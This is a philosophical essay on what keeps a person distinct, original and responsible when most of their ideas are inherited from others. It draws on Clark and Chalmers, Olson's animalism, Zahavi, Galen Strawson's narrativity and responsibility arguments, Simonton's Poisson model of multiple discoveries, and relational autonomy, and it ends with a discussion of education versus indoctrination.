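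We can't tell which view is right by taking the resource away. Clark and Chalmers point out that removing the outside part of a system lowers the person's performance, just as removing part of the brain would. But a climber also does worse without a rope, and an eddy disappears if you remove the boulder that causes it, even though the boulder was never part of the eddy.

Evidence that people treat outside information much like their own memories is also not enough to show that the mind extends beyond the body. The psychologist Wayne Gray and his colleagues studied how people choose between remembering something and looking it up again, and Clark took their work as support for the extended mind. Rupert disputes this in *Extended cognition and the priority of cognitive systems* (2012). Even if people simply pick whichever takes less time, a commuter might choose between walking and taking the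 bus in the same way, and that would not make the bus part of the commuter's body.

In *Is Cognition Embedded or Extended?*, Wheeler (2013) asks whether people who gesture while working something out are literally thinking with their hands. He argues elsewhere that "it's the practice of science that ultimately calls the metaphysical shots". On this approach, we should accept that minds can extend beyond the body if the best explanations of intelligent behaviour need categories that include things both inside and outside the body.

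One question is whether a person and a resource together follow the detailed laws psychologists have found in individual minds. If new entries in Otto's notebook disrupted old memories in his brain the way new memories do, Adams and Aizawa would have to reconsider. Wegner's experiment tested for an effect of this kind in couples and found one, but it apparently occurred inside each partner's head.

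The other is how easily someone can replace the resource. Researchers could secretly swap a man's old notebook for a typed copy with the same facts in a different order. If he managed just as well the next day, almost any other store of those facts could replace the notebook, as we would expect if it were scaffolding. If he took months to recover, his brain and that particular notebook must have adapted to each other. A test for couples would be whether a wife remembers more of her wedding with her husband than with a stranger who has memorised everything he knows about it. Even if she clearly did, Sterelny could call her husband unusually personal scaffolding rather than part of her mind, but the result would show that the couple is worth studying as a unit.

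Until researchers have better evidence of this kind, scaffolding is the safer description of nearly all the cases. It explains why people do badly without their tools and each other, and it leaves psychologists with a stable subject to study. The extended mind still reasonably describes a few people like Otto. The boundary claim is therefore the weakest part of the eddy view so far, but the rest of the view doesn't depend on it, because a person can rely on other people for the meaning of her words, the way she does sums and some of her memories, and still do her thinking inside her own head.

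## What keeps one person distinct from others?

Even if the woman on the stalled train does all her thinking inside her own head, nearly everything she thinks with came from other people. If the friend she is meeting grew up in the same town and went to the same school, much of the same material is in that friend's head. What makes them two people?

"Distinct" can mean two things. Two new copies of a paperback have the same words on every page, but you can burn one and keep the other. Philosophers call the copies qualitatively identical but numerically distinct. Someone who worries about having no individuality may fear being just like everybody else, or not being a separate person at all. Inherited ideas could certainly make people alike, but it is much harder to see how they could make two people into a single person.

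### A mixture nobody else has

The answer that best suits the eddy view is that each person combines common materials in their own way. A mixture can be unique even if people differ in only a few ways. If people differed in only 75 yes-or-no traits, such as whether they speak Spanish or believe in ghosts, and a coin toss decided each one, the chance that any two of the eight billion people alive had the same 75 answers would be less than one in a thousand. Real traits tend to go together, so it would take more than 75, but an adult knows thousands of words, faces and stories. Learners also rebuild much of what they receive, so even sisters end up with different versions of it.

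This explains why people differ, but not why they are separate. The philosopher Dan Zahavi, in *Individuality and community* (2022), takes an argument from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology (the study of first-person experience). I could come to have the same kinds of experiences, beliefs and preferences as you without becoming you. So the contents of my mind can't be what makes me a different subject from you. If a stranger in another city shared all the train passenger's beliefs, tastes and habits, they would still be two women.

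### The animal in the chair

A living body separates people much more simply. Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*, argues that each of us is a human animal, meaning that you and a certain animal are one and the same thing. His argument is short:

1. There is a human animal sitting in your chair.
2. That animal is thinking.
3. You are the one and only thinking being sitting in your chair.
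4. So you are that animal.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises. Few philosophers deny that there are human animals. Those who deny that the animal in your chair can think have to explain why it can't, given its healthy human brain and long education. The last option is that both you and the animal are thinking your thoughts. Olson finds this hard to believe, and says it would also leave you unable to tell which of the two you were, since the animal would have the same reasons as you to believe it was the person.

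Defenders of two thinkers can reply that the word "I" may refer only to persons, so when the animal says "I am a person", it is correctly saying that *you* are one. Brueckner and Buford (2009), in *Thinking Animals and Epistemology*, object that Olson's argument, as he first gave it in an earlier book, relies on an implausible premise about knowledge. Even if they are right, there would still be two thinkers wherever there seems to be one, which is a lot to accept in order to avoid the conclusion that we are animals.

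Most philosophers who reject animalism do so because of an imaginary operation in which surgeons move your cerebrum, the upper part of the brain, into another head. The patient who wakes up remembers your life and has your personality, so it seems that you have moved. The animal has stayed behind without its cerebrum, so if you moved, you are not that animal. Olson answers that we naturally judge the patient to be you because, in real life, anyone who is mentally just like you is you. He also points out that surgeons could put each half of your cerebrum into a different head. Both patients would remember your life, but they could not both be you, because there are two of them. Memory and personality are therefore not always enough to make someone you.

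They may not be necessary either. Most people believe they were once a foetus, which had no memories or opinions to pass on to them. When a man falls into a permanent vegetative state, his family may say his life has lost its value, but they don't usually think the living thing in the hospital bed is something other than him.

Olson observes that in every actual case, the number of people we count is the number of human animals. (Conjoined twins who share most of their organs are a possible exception, since they are clearly two people but arguably one animal.) The eddy view can accept most of this. An eddy needs a boulder or a bank to form around, and the self claim already refers to the pattern that transmitted material forms *in one body*. But the animal existed before it had learned anything from anyone, and it could outlive everything it learned, so if you are the animal, you aren't the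 pattern.

*The body social* argues that researchers must choose between a bodily self and a social one, because a self as a whole can't be both. They only have to choose if one word must cover both the animal and what it has learned. Mead would have said that a human animal acquires a self, as it acquires an accent. Olson allows for this, since an animal can also be a socialist or a mathematician. On this reading, the eddy is something a person has rather than what a person is.

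### Whose headache is it?

When you have a headache, the pain is there for you from the start, and you don't have to wonder whose it is. Zahavi takes this first-person character to be a minimal self. It is the way anyone has any experience at all. It doesn't exist apart from experiences, so it isn't a soul or a brain that owns them. It needs no language and no idea of oneself.

Zahavi mainly argues that social life could shape experience without being what makes it possible. If culture created the first-person character of experience, a crying newborn would not yet be feeling distress. Defenders of this view would then have to explain how talking to a creature with no experience could give it experience, and Zahavi says that none of the writers he criticises has tried. This is a strong argument against extreme versions of the construction claim, though it only shifts the burden of proof.

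A more serious objection is that Zahavi may not have found a *self*. *I Me Mine* argues that he and others move too quickly from the fact that my experiences are "for me" to the conclusion that they contain a minimal self, since something can be for someone without containing them, as a letter is. A person could agree that every pain is a pain for somebody and still hold, with Hume, that the stream of experience contains only pains, colours, thoughts and so on.

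Others accept the minimal self but doubt that it comes before all social contact. *Minimal self-consciousness and the flying man argument* describes the suggestion that a foetus already interacts with its mother in the womb, so its experience may involve another person from the beginning. The paper leaves open whether a foetus can tell itself from another *person*, and not just from everything else. Even if it can, the mother isn't passing on ideas, so her contact might make the minimal self social without making it part of what a culture transmits.

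The minimal self also explains only part of what keeps people distinct. If two people have headaches at once, there are two headaches because each person feels only their own. But everyone's experience is "for me" in the same way, so this feature can't explain what makes one stream of experience mine and another yours, just as the word "here" doesn't tell you where anyone is. Zahavi, following Husserl, accepts that the minimal self distinguishes subjects only formally. It also doesn't connect today's experiences with yesterday's.

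If Zahavi is right, the eddy view can't account for the minimal self, because nobody transmitted it. Its claim about the self would then have to allow for one thing besides the pattern. This would be a real but narrow concession, since a minimal self has no opinions, character or name.

### A past of one's own

The woman on the train and her friend both remember last Tuesday's phone call, but from opposite ends of the line. Two people can learn the same song, but they can't both live through an event from the same place at the same time. Husserl thought a person's character forms through a history of this kind. That history includes adopting other people's convictions, sometimes after working out the reasons for them and sometimes without noticing.

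What happened to someone is a better basis for telling them apart from others than what they remember. Galen Strawson's *Against Narrativity* mentions John Dean, who testified at the Watergate hearings about his conversations with President Nixon. Tapes of the conversations later showed that Dean was right about where each person stood but often wrong about what they had said in a given conversation. He had still taken part in the conversations as they happened, even though he remembered them slightly differently.

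But something has to link the events in a person's history. To find out which events belong to Dean's past, you would follow his body from room to room. Olson's two patients, each with half a cerebrum, would remember the same childhood, and you could tell their pasts apart only by tracing where each body had been. So history adds a great deal to our idea of who someone is, but the body still keeps people separate.

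The eddy view can include personal history, because eddies have histories too. But "the pattern that the transmitted material forms" is too narrow a description of a person, because not everything that shapes a person is transmitted. A woman who burned her hand as a child may be careful with pans for the rest of her life, even if nobody ever warned her about them.

Each person normally has one body, one stream of experience and one history. *The Artificial Self* (2026) argues that human identity rests on four supports that AI systems lack or have in a very different form: a body with a clear edge, a single continuous stream of experience, thoughts that others can't easily read, and a society that treats people as persons. Developers can pause an AI system, run many copies of it at once, return it to an earlier state, and inspect or edit its computations. The system's "I" might therefore refer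 to the trained network, the character it presents, one conversation, or all the copies running at that moment. People also identify with families and nations, but the individual person is their obvious default. The comparison suggests that transmitted material alone can't determine how many selves there are, since a thousand copies could contain exactly the same material.

### People who don't see their lives as a story

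Dennett, who describes the self as a "centre of narrative gravity", assumes that people make sense of themselves by telling stories. Galen Strawson says he doesn't do this himself. He remembers falling out of a boat, with the water rushing up towards him, and he knows that it happened to the human being called Galen Strawson. But he has no sense that the *self* he is now was there. He calls people like himself Episodic. Diachronic people naturally feel that the self they are now existed in the past and will exist in the future. He suspects the difference is largely genetic and that both kinds of people exist in every culture.

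Strawson doesn't attribute this to a bad memory. He cites the novelist John Updike, who remembered his life in detail but said he had a persistent sensation of just beginning. Strawson also thinks the past can shape someone without their dwelling on it, as years of practice shape a musician's playing even when the musician isn't thinking about them.

Strawson disputes the claims that all normal people experience their lives as a narrative and that they need to do so to live well. The philosopher Charles Taylor, for example, holds that we must understand our lives as an unfolding story, a kind of quest for the good. Strawson replies that Taylor and his allies are generalizing from their own experience. Even a Diachronic person might live one disjointed year after another and never look for a pattern in them.

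*Spectator to One's Own Life* objects that Strawson's argument rests on his report about himself, and that a life like the one he describes would probably be fragmented and would certainly lack integrity. The first objection is fair, especially since Hurlburt's volunteers had trouble describing even a single moment accurately, but it applies equally to people who report that their lives feel like stories. The charge of fragmentation is less convincing, because Strawson never denies that he is the same human being from year to year, and that may be all a person needs to remember to keep a promise.

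Strawson describes "Episodic" people, who tend not to see their lives as stories. If even a few such people exist, a life story can't be what keeps people distinct, because an Episodic person is as separate from other people as anyone else is.

### Bloch's blob

The anthropologist Maurice Bloch grew so lost among his colleagues' definitions of "self", "person", "individual" and similar words that he decided to call the whole lot "the blob". Bloch (2011), in *The Blob*, argues that their disputes run together several levels of one thing:

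- a sense of where one's body is, that it is one's own, and that one causes one's own actions, which all animals must have in some form
- a sense of continuing through time, which some other animals share
- an autobiography that one can draw on, which all humans have from the age of about three or four
- talk about oneself, including theories of what a self is

(Bloch calls the sense of continuing through time the "minimal self", but it involves considerably more than Zahavi's minimal self does.)

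Bloch thinks anthropologists have drawn conclusions about the whole self from the way people talk. In the remote villages where he worked in Madagascar, people seldom discussed their feelings or motives, and spoke much more about roles, rights and duties. Bloch's explanation is that the villagers often consider talk about inner states inappropriate, while many Londoners enjoy it. An anthropologist might instead report that the villagers have a different kind of self from people in London.

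Bloch borrows Strawson's terms and treats Diachronic people as those who like to tell others about their inner lives. This isn't quite what Strawson meant. A villager could be Diachronic, feeling strongly that she is the same self as the girl she remembers, and never mention it to anyone. Bloch's argument still holds, and the correction may strengthen it, because it makes it even harder to infer what people's selves are like from how much they talk about them. His evidence that animals have a sense of continuity is weaker, since it includes Hauser's unreplicated study of tamarins.

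Bloch rejects the idea that biology supplies the lower levels and culture supplies the talk, because the levels affect one another. He compares people to icebergs, which are mostly under water, but says the comparison is misleading because the visible parts of different people join up. Through conversation and shared activity, each person's autobiography forms partly out of other people's, including those of people long dead. This is close to Mead's eddy, except that it applies mainly to the upper levels, since other people contribute very little to a person's sense of where their own feet are.

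People can also lose some levels and keep others. *Concepts of self in dementia research* uses a similar scheme, treating the minimal, bodily, reflective and social aspects of the self as separate topics. A man with severe dementia may lose the convictions his family thought most typical of him, but if someone puts a hand on his shoulder, he can presumably still feel that *he* is the one being touched.

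### Different selves, or different ideas of the self?

Some researchers have claimed that being separate is a Western idea. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz wrote in 1974 that the Western picture of the person as a bounded, unique centre of awareness is "a rather peculiar idea within the context of the world's cultures". One of his examples was a young man in Java who did everything he could to appear calm after his wife suddenly died. Zahavi asks why a rule about showing grief should bear on whether the man was a centre of awareness; he may have been hiding his grief because it was his own.

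Marilyn Strathern's account of Melanesian persons as "dividuals" rather than individuals is harder to dismiss. *People are STRANGE* summarizes her view as treating each person as a "composite site", with aspects of the self in other people and aspects of other people in the self. Bloch notes that her analysis draws on rituals, which show how people represent their relationships, not what it is like to be them. But Strathern could be right about *persons*, as opposed to selves, since nobody can be a brother or a debtor alone. That would not require two Melanesians to feel the same pain.

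The most influential claim of this kind came from the psychologists Hazel Rose Markus and Shinobu Kitayama in 1991. They argued that Western cultures encourage an "independent" view of the self as separate, stable and unique, while most other cultures encourage an "interdependent" view, in which people see themselves as connected to others and adapt to the situation. Zahavi complains that they shift between saying that cultures have different ideas of the self and saying that the selves differ. They wrote, for example, that in some cultures the individual is no longer "the primary unit of consciousness". In a later article, they cited as evidence a study in which 64 per cent of European-American mothers, but only 8 per cent of Chinese mothers, stressed building a child's sense of self as a goal. The study shows what mothers want for their children, but it doesn't bear on whether each child's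 experiences, such as a stomach ache, are felt by that child alone.

Zahavi accepts that some experiences involve other people in the way Markus and Kitayama describe. He imagines a student whose parents are immigrants, listening to a teacher say that immigrants exploit the welfare state. Although the teacher hasn't mentioned her, the student feels ashamed because her relationship to her parents is part of who she takes herself to be. Seeing a blue sky doesn't depend on her parents in this way.

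The contrast between independent and interdependent cultures is too simple, even as a description of people's ideas. In *Beyond the 'East–West' Dichotomy*, Vignoles, Owe and colleagues (2016) found seven separate ways of being independent or interdependent. They gave 62 statements about the self to 2,924 students in 16 nations, then tested a revised set on 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 nations. Earlier questionnaires had included few statements worded in the opposite direction, so people who tend to agree with everything could score as both independent and interdependent. Vignoles and colleagues added reversed statements and corrected for this tendency.

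| Aspect of life | More independent | More interdependent |
|---|---|---|
| Defining yourself | Being different from others | Being similar to others |
| Experiencing yourself | Self-contained | Connected to others |
| Making decisions | Directing yourself | Open to others' influence |
| Looking after yourself | Relying on yourself | Depending on others |
| Moving between situations | Staying the same | Changing with the company |
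| Communicating | Saying what you think | Keeping the peace |
| Conflicting interests | Putting your own first | Putting others first |

A culture that encourages people to be independent in one way may well encourage them to depend on others in another. Across the cultural groups, correlations between the different ways of being independent ran from about −0.89 to 0.88, and almost half were negative. If cultures ranged along one line from independent to interdependent, a culture that scored high on one of these ways should tend to score high on the rest.

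Western groups are not uniformly independent, either. According to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Beyond East and West Differences*, the Western groups scored below average on self-reliance and on staying the same around different people. *Outside the "Cultural Binary"* reports that Latin American societies value the group at least as strongly as East Asian societies do, but also emphasize most forms of independence at least as strongly as Western societies do.

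These are people's descriptions of themselves, so they can show that ideas and habits differ between cultures, but not that some people's experience has no single owner. One of the statements is that if someone in your family is sad, you feel the sadness "as if it were your own". To agree with that, you have to be able to tell your own sadness from theirs, which suggests that your experience does have a single owner.

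Zahavi thinks close communities depend on this difference, because a "we" is a first-person *plural*. Other people can work out your social class or blood type from the facts. But you can't be part of a "we" without in some way endorsing your membership yourself, according to a University of Copenhagen (2025) article on his book *Being We*.

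## Can a person made of inherited ideas be an author, and answerable?

A person can be separate from everybody else and still have little control over what she thinks. Other people supplied most of the ideas in the train passenger's head, including her standards for judging ideas. If she only passes on what she received, she deserves no credit for a good idea, and it is hard to see how anyone could blame her for breaking a promise.

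### Rebelling against memes

Dawkins claimed that humans can "rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators", meaning both genes and memes. His example of rebelling against genes was contraception. But people learn about contraception from other people, so they are using memes to rebel against their genes. It is less obvious what they could use to rebel against memes. Dennett thought they could only use other memes, since earlier memes have already shaped the people who would rebel.

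People can still criticise the ideas they inherit. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their beliefs to sailors who can only rebuild their ship at sea. They can replace any plank while standing on others, and may eventually replace them all. Similarly, a student can use her parents' respect for honesty to criticise their religion, and later use something she learned at university to question their idea of honesty.

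Dennett listed inherited ideas that are hard to remove because they weaken whatever might get rid of them. Faith discourages the kind of judgement that might count against it. Chain letters include warnings about terrible things that happened to people who broke the chain. A conspiracy theorist who finds no evidence of the conspiracy takes this as a sign of how powerful the conspirators are. Dennett also listed tolerance and free speech, but they are protected differently. People in a country with free speech can still publish arguments against it, whereas the conspiracy theorist has a way to dismiss every argument before hearing it.

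A set of inherited beliefs can be consistent and still be false. But people can also check their beliefs against experience, in ways that nobody taught them and that don't depend on what they believe. A farmer whose father told him to plant in March will notice if frost kills his seedlings every year. So people who criticise their culture from within don't have to rely only on what it gave them. This is usually enough to make rebellion possible, though it can be slow, and they may replace the wrong beliefs.

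### Would somebody else have thought of it?

Being an author seems to require more than being a critic. If new ideas are combinations of old ones, and everybody has access to the old ones, perhaps someone else would soon have produced any given idea.

There is a good deal of evidence for this in science. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, called them "multiples" and noted that people had repeatedly rediscovered the idea that multiples matter. Two years earlier he had said that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*).

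Merton argued that individuals aren't interchangeable, because a genius does the work of many lesser scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries between them. He also warned that a discovery is "inevitable" only under certain conditions, which nobody had properly identified. Historians usually don't know how many people tried to solve a problem and failed.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tried to explain multiples as the result of chance. His *Scientific Creativity* (2021) describes discoveries as new combinations of existing ideas, and says most such combinations turn out to be useless. In 1978, he compared the historical record of multiples with the Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when it has many independent chances to happen, each of them small.

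Suppose 100 scientists could each make a certain discovery, each has a 1 in 100 chance of making it, and none of them knows about the others. On average, one of them will make it. But the chance that all 100 miss it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. In general, if the average number of discoverers is *m*, the probability that exactly *k* people make the discovery is:

P(*k*) = *e*⁻ᵐ *m*ᵏ / *k*!

When the average, *m*, is 1, scientists miss about 37 per cent of possible discoveries, make 37 per cent once, and make 26 per cent more than once. We would therefore expect a long list of multiples even if scientists missed more than a third of possible discoveries, so multiples alone can't show that discoveries are inevitable. For scientists to miss fewer than one in a hundred, *m* would have to be nearly 5.

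The model also gives a figure for how much a particular discoverer matters. Out of 1,000 possible discoveries, 368 have one discoverer, 184 have two, 61 have three and so on, for a total of 1,000 discoverers. Only the 368 sole discoverers found something that would otherwise have gone undiscovered, so any given discoverer in this imaginary world has about a 37 per cent chance of being one of them.

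Real discoveries don't fit the curve very well. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, examined four datasets, including Merton's 264 cases and Simonton's list of 1,434. In all four, a few discoveries had far more independent discoverers than a Poisson distribution would predict. Li and colleagues still conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions. But a simple explanation for the pattern is that scientists pay much more attention to some problems than to others, which could mean that they miss more discoveries than the curve implies. In the last column of the table, half of the possible discoveries average 0.2 discoverers and half average 1.8, so the overall average is still 1.

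| People who make the discovery | Equal attention to every problem | Unequal attention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 49% |
| One | 37% | 23% |
| Two or more | 26% | 28% |

When attention is unequal, there are slightly more multiples, but scientists miss nearly half of the possible discoveries. Historical lists can't show this directly because they leave out what nobody discovered.

It is also hard to tell whether two discoveries were independent. In their largest dataset, Li and colleagues treated influential papers that had displaced the same earlier paper as multiples. One of their examples is the structure of DNA. Watson and Crick published on it in 1953, as did Franklin and Gosling, but Watson had seen one of Franklin and Gosling's X-ray photographs before he and Crick built their model.

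Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects estimates based on ordinary research instead of famous cases. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 63 per cent said that someone else had beaten them to a result at least once. From their answers about current work, Clancy estimates that the chance of being beaten on any one project was about 2.5 per cent. A study of protein structures found that more than one team had independently worked out 2.9 per cent of them. Disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02 per cent of US patents.

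If the chance that someone else will publish an idea stays at 2 or 3 per cent a year, there is a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody will publish it within twenty years. If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, as it might be for an idea that everyone can see is important, that falls to 12 per cent. These figures are rough, since the yearly chance may change as a field develops. Clancy also describes how the Cold War kept American and Soviet mathematicians apart. Persi Diaconis, an American, was stuck on a problem for twenty years and found nobody in the United States who could help, although Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on problems of that kind.

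Individuals probably matter most for discoveries whose importance wasn't obvious beforehand. When Alexander Fleming came back from a holiday, he found that a mould had ruined one of his bacterial cultures and was killing the bacteria around it. Simonton says that most bacteriologists of the time would have sterilised the dish and used it again. If Fleming had done that, penicillin might not have been discovered until someone equally curious found a similarly spoiled dish.

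### Being replaceable and being an author

*Researchers aren't the story* suggests that it may be misleading to attribute a discovery to a single researcher if someone else would have made it the following year. This is a good reason to share credit, but not to withhold it from everyone, since two people who independently solve the same crossword have both solved it.

Simonton's measure of a person's creativity fits this well. He multiplies three quantities:

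*c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

Here *p* is how likely the idea was to occur to the person at the start, *u* is how useful it turns out to be, and *v* is how much they already knew about its usefulness. All three run from 0 to 1. An idea with *p* = 0.2, *u* = 0.8 and *v* = 0.5 scores 0.32. Nobody can measure these numbers precisely, but they all concern the thinker's own situation. Darwin had thought of natural selection before Wallace did, but Wallace didn't know that, so it would not lower his score.

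None of the counts of multiples included works of art, so we can't use the 37 per cent to estimate how many symphonies would have gone unwritten without their composers. Simonton gives some reasons to expect fewer multiples in art. Physicists have to respect logic and the facts, whereas a novelist can break the laws of physics, and Picasso could put whatever he liked into a painting.

But part of the difference comes from how we decide whether two works are the same. We say Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus despite their different symbols, but we say two poets who use different words wrote different poems. Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* was as unrepeatable as *Hamlet* if we judge it by its wording, even though Wallace had the same central idea. Art may also have something like multiples if we judge it by its ideas, as we do calculus. Several European painters gave up recognisable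 subjects within a few years of 1910, though they weren't working in complete isolation.

If an author doesn't have to be irreplaceable, we need another account of what makes a work theirs. Dennett (1998), in *Memes*, notes that people produce things such as faeces every day without taking an author's pride in them, and asks why we should feel prouder of what comes out of a brain full of other people's memes. His answer is that we identify with some of our memes, and that we do so because other memes we carry encourage us to.

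This may explain the pride, but identifying with a work isn't enough to make you its author. In 1976 an American court found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the tune of "My Sweet Lord" from an earlier hit, "He's So Fine". He sincerely believed the tune was his own, but authorship also depends on how the work came about. A composer who rearranges familiar chords, throws out the versions that don't work and keeps one that does has shaped the song, even though every chord came from somebody else.

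Dennett's comparison with animal breeding is more helpful. Breeders produced the dachshund by choosing which existing dogs would have puppies, and it has short legs because people wanted it to. In the same way, ideas can evolve by selection and still be the work of someone who deliberately selected them. The breeders are also answerable for the bad backs that dachshunds are prone to.

Dennett provides an odd example of why authorship matters. In his 1989 lecture he quoted a letter in which Mozart supposedly says that musical ideas crowd into his mind and that he has nothing to do with it. A colleague then told him that the letter was a forgery. Dennett printed the quotation anyway, with a note that ideas are independent of their authors once they exist. That may be true of a tune, but the letter was supposed to be testimony about how Mozart composed. It can't serve as testimony if Mozart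 didn't write it, because nobody who knew how he composed is vouching for it.

### Strawson's argument that no one is ultimately responsible

Vouching for something makes a person answerable for it, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can be answerable in the fullest sense. Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, gives what he calls the Basic Argument:

1. You do what you do because of the way you are.
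2. So to be ultimately responsible for what you do, you must be ultimately responsible for the way you are, at least in some mental respects.
3. For that, you must have chosen to be that way, and you can only have made the choice on the basis of values you already had.
4. You must then be responsible for those values too, so you must have chosen them on the basis of still earlier values.
5. This goes back without end. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is ultimately responsible for anything.

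Suppose the woman on the train used to be unreliable and decided at twenty to change. She did so because she hated letting people down, and she hated it because of how her grandmother had brought her up. Strawson accepts that she changed herself but denies that this makes her ultimately responsible for the result, because she didn't choose what made her want to change.

Strawson uses "ultimate" responsibility to mean the kind that could make it just to punish people forever in hell or reward them forever in heaven. You can think that people have it without believing in heaven or hell. In his example, you are about to buy a cake with your last ten-pound note when you see someone collecting for Oxfam on the steps of the shop, and it seems completely clear that what you do next is up to you.

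People don't become ultimately responsible for their choices if some of those choices are matters of chance. The philosopher Robert Kane argues that when people struggle between duty and desire, nothing settles the outcome in advance, and that these efforts make them who they are. Strawson replies that if chance helped to decide the outcome, the person was merely lucky. The same reply applies to Mead's "I". The ball player can't know exactly how he will throw until he has thrown, but that doesn't make him ultimately responsible for the throw.

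Others imagine a self that stands apart from a person's character and makes the final decision. Strawson answers that this self, too, would decide as it did because of the way it was, so the same question would arise about it.

The eddy view doesn't make any of this worse. Inherited ideas are only one of the many things about ourselves that we didn't choose, and Strawson's argument would apply equally to someone who got their whole character from their genes or from a god.

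The second step is the most doubtful. Hartman says in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that some common-sense ideas about responsibility support the demand that people create themselves, while others contradict it. Strawson himself recognises that people strongly tend to think someone who knowingly faces a choice is responsible for it, wherever their character came from. He considers this a mistake, though he says in an interview, *The Buck Stops -- Where?*, that he can't really accept his own conclusion.

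Strawson is probably right about heaven and hell, but much of what people mean by responsibility doesn't depend on them. If the woman arrives late because her train broke down, her friend will excuse her. If she is late because she stayed at home to finish a film, it won't help to point out that nobody creates their own character. Her friend wants an explanation, perhaps an apology, and a better effort next time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility*, sceptics deny that anyone has the kind of responsibility needed to justify backward-looking blame, resentment and retributive punishment. The friend can ask for an explanation, an apology and a better effort without assuming that the woman deserves to suffer.

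### Endorsing a desire, and learning how to

We still need to explain why the film is a worse excuse than the train. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggested in 1971 that what matters is a person's attitude to their own desires. He imagined two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates it and wishes that something else would move him to act. The other is glad of it and would try to restore it if it faded. Neither can resist the drug, but the willing addict takes it with a desire that he has made his own, while the unwilling addict is like a bystander to his. (Frankfurt added a third addict, who has cravings but doesn't care which of them wins, and called him a "wanton".)

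Frankfurt didn't think it mattered how someone acquired a desire or their approval of it. On this view, people made of inherited ideas can be committed to a value without having invented it. A man may have learned from his father to care about fairness and, on reflection, be glad that he did.

But the approval may come from the same upbringing as the desire. Dennett makes this point when he explains why we identify with some of our memes. In 1987 the philosopher Susan Wolf described a troubling case. JoJo is the favourite son of a cruel dictator, and he goes along with his father to watch him govern. He grows up to imprison and torture people on a whim. When he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he answers yes. On Frankfurt's account, JoJo's will is fully his own. Wolf argued that he is nevertheless not responsible, because his childhood left him unable to see that what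 he does is wrong.

JoJo lacks an ability rather than an endorsement. Many feminist philosophers treat autonomy as such an ability and argue that people can develop it only with others' help. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar called this approach "relational autonomy" in the title of a collection they edited in 2000. Diana Meyers, for instance, described autonomy as a set of skills for finding out what one wants, imagining other ways to live, and acting on one's conclusions when others disagree. A girl starts to learn these skills when an adult asks her why she wants something and listens to the answer.

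The best reply to the worry about inherited ideas is that an ability learned from others is still one's own to use. A woman whose parents chose her swimming teacher can really swim, and she can swim where she likes, including away from the teacher. Similarly, other people may have taught her to weigh reasons, but they haven't fixed what she will conclude. Strawson could reply that she was lucky to have good teachers, and he would be right. People therefore differ in how answerable they are, through no fault of their own, and this is a reason to be lenient with someone who had bad teachers.

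Philosophers disagree about how much autonomy requires. Suppose a woman has grown up in a community where wives obey their husbands, and she approves of this. Some relational theorists hold that nobody can be autonomous while accepting such a subordinate position. This view risks dismissing whatever she says in her own defence. If autonomy is a matter of skills, we have to find out whether she has thought hard about the alternatives and has her reasons, or is unable to imagine living any other way.

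### Education or indoctrination?

A school that teaches these skills and a school that trains children to worship a dictator both give children ideas they didn't choose and couldn't have judged at the time. Most people are sure that the first is education and the second is indoctrination, but it is hard to say why.

The philosopher of education Ivan Snook proposed in 1972 that a teacher indoctrinates pupils if she means them to believe something whatever the evidence. This definition covers the cynical propagandist, but not a sincere teacher who grew up in the dictatorship, believes every word and thinks she is helping her pupils to reason. Her pupils may end up just as unable to doubt the dictator as the propagandist's. Snook's definition also seems to include a father who tells his three-year-old never to run into the road. He wants her to believe that it is dangerous whatever she thinks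 she has noticed about the traffic, and nobody would call that indoctrination. Intention matters a great deal when we decide whom to blame, but we learn less from it about what has happened to the child.

Educators can't rely only on giving reasons, because small children can't follow most of them. Children learn to talk without any argument for calling a dog a dog, and many learn their multiplication tables by chanting them. They have to accept a good deal on trust before they have anything to reason with. This makes it hard to distinguish educators from indoctrinators by saying that educators give reasons while indoctrinators use methods such as repetition, authority and fear.

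John Christman's account of autonomy suggests a more careful test of how people acquire ideas. He asks whether a person would have resisted acquiring a desire if she had paid attention to the process. We can ask the same about beliefs. Most adults don't mind finding out that they learned their multiplication tables by chanting, but someone who discovers that her school hid every unflattering fact about the dictator may well feel cheated. For Christman, the person's reaction counts only if she can reflect properly. The difficulty returns here, because a thoroughly indoctrinated woman might say that she is grateful to her teachers for beating the doubt out of her.

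A better test of whether teaching is education is whether people can later respond to reasons for and against what they learned. Someone who learned that 7 × 8 = 56 by chanting can check it by counting out seven rows of eight coins. The dictator's former pupil may treat all evidence against the dictator as a foreign lie, much like Dennett's conspiracy theorist.

A person can be open to reasons without being ready to change their mind. Few decent people would accept torture for fun just because they couldn't answer a clever argument for it, and their refusal doesn't show that they were indoctrinated. They can usually say why torture is wrong, listen to the argument and look for the mistake in it. It is more worrying if someone can't bear to hear an objection or thinks doubt itself is a sin.

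A closed mind also doesn't prove that there was an indoctrinator. A man whose teachers encouraged him to question everything can still talk himself into a conspiracy theory alone. So indoctrination has to be defined by its effect. It is teaching that leaves people less able to respond to reasons about what they have learned, whether or not the teacher intends this. Methods such as punishing questions and keeping children away from anyone who disagrees matter because they are likely to have this effect.

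Openness to reasons is also a value that schools put into children without asking them, but children can apply it to itself. A pupil who has learned to ask for reasons can ask why she should always want them, and may conclude that it is sometimes better to trust a friend than to demand proof. She would have no similar way to find out whether to question the dictator if she had been taught never to do so.

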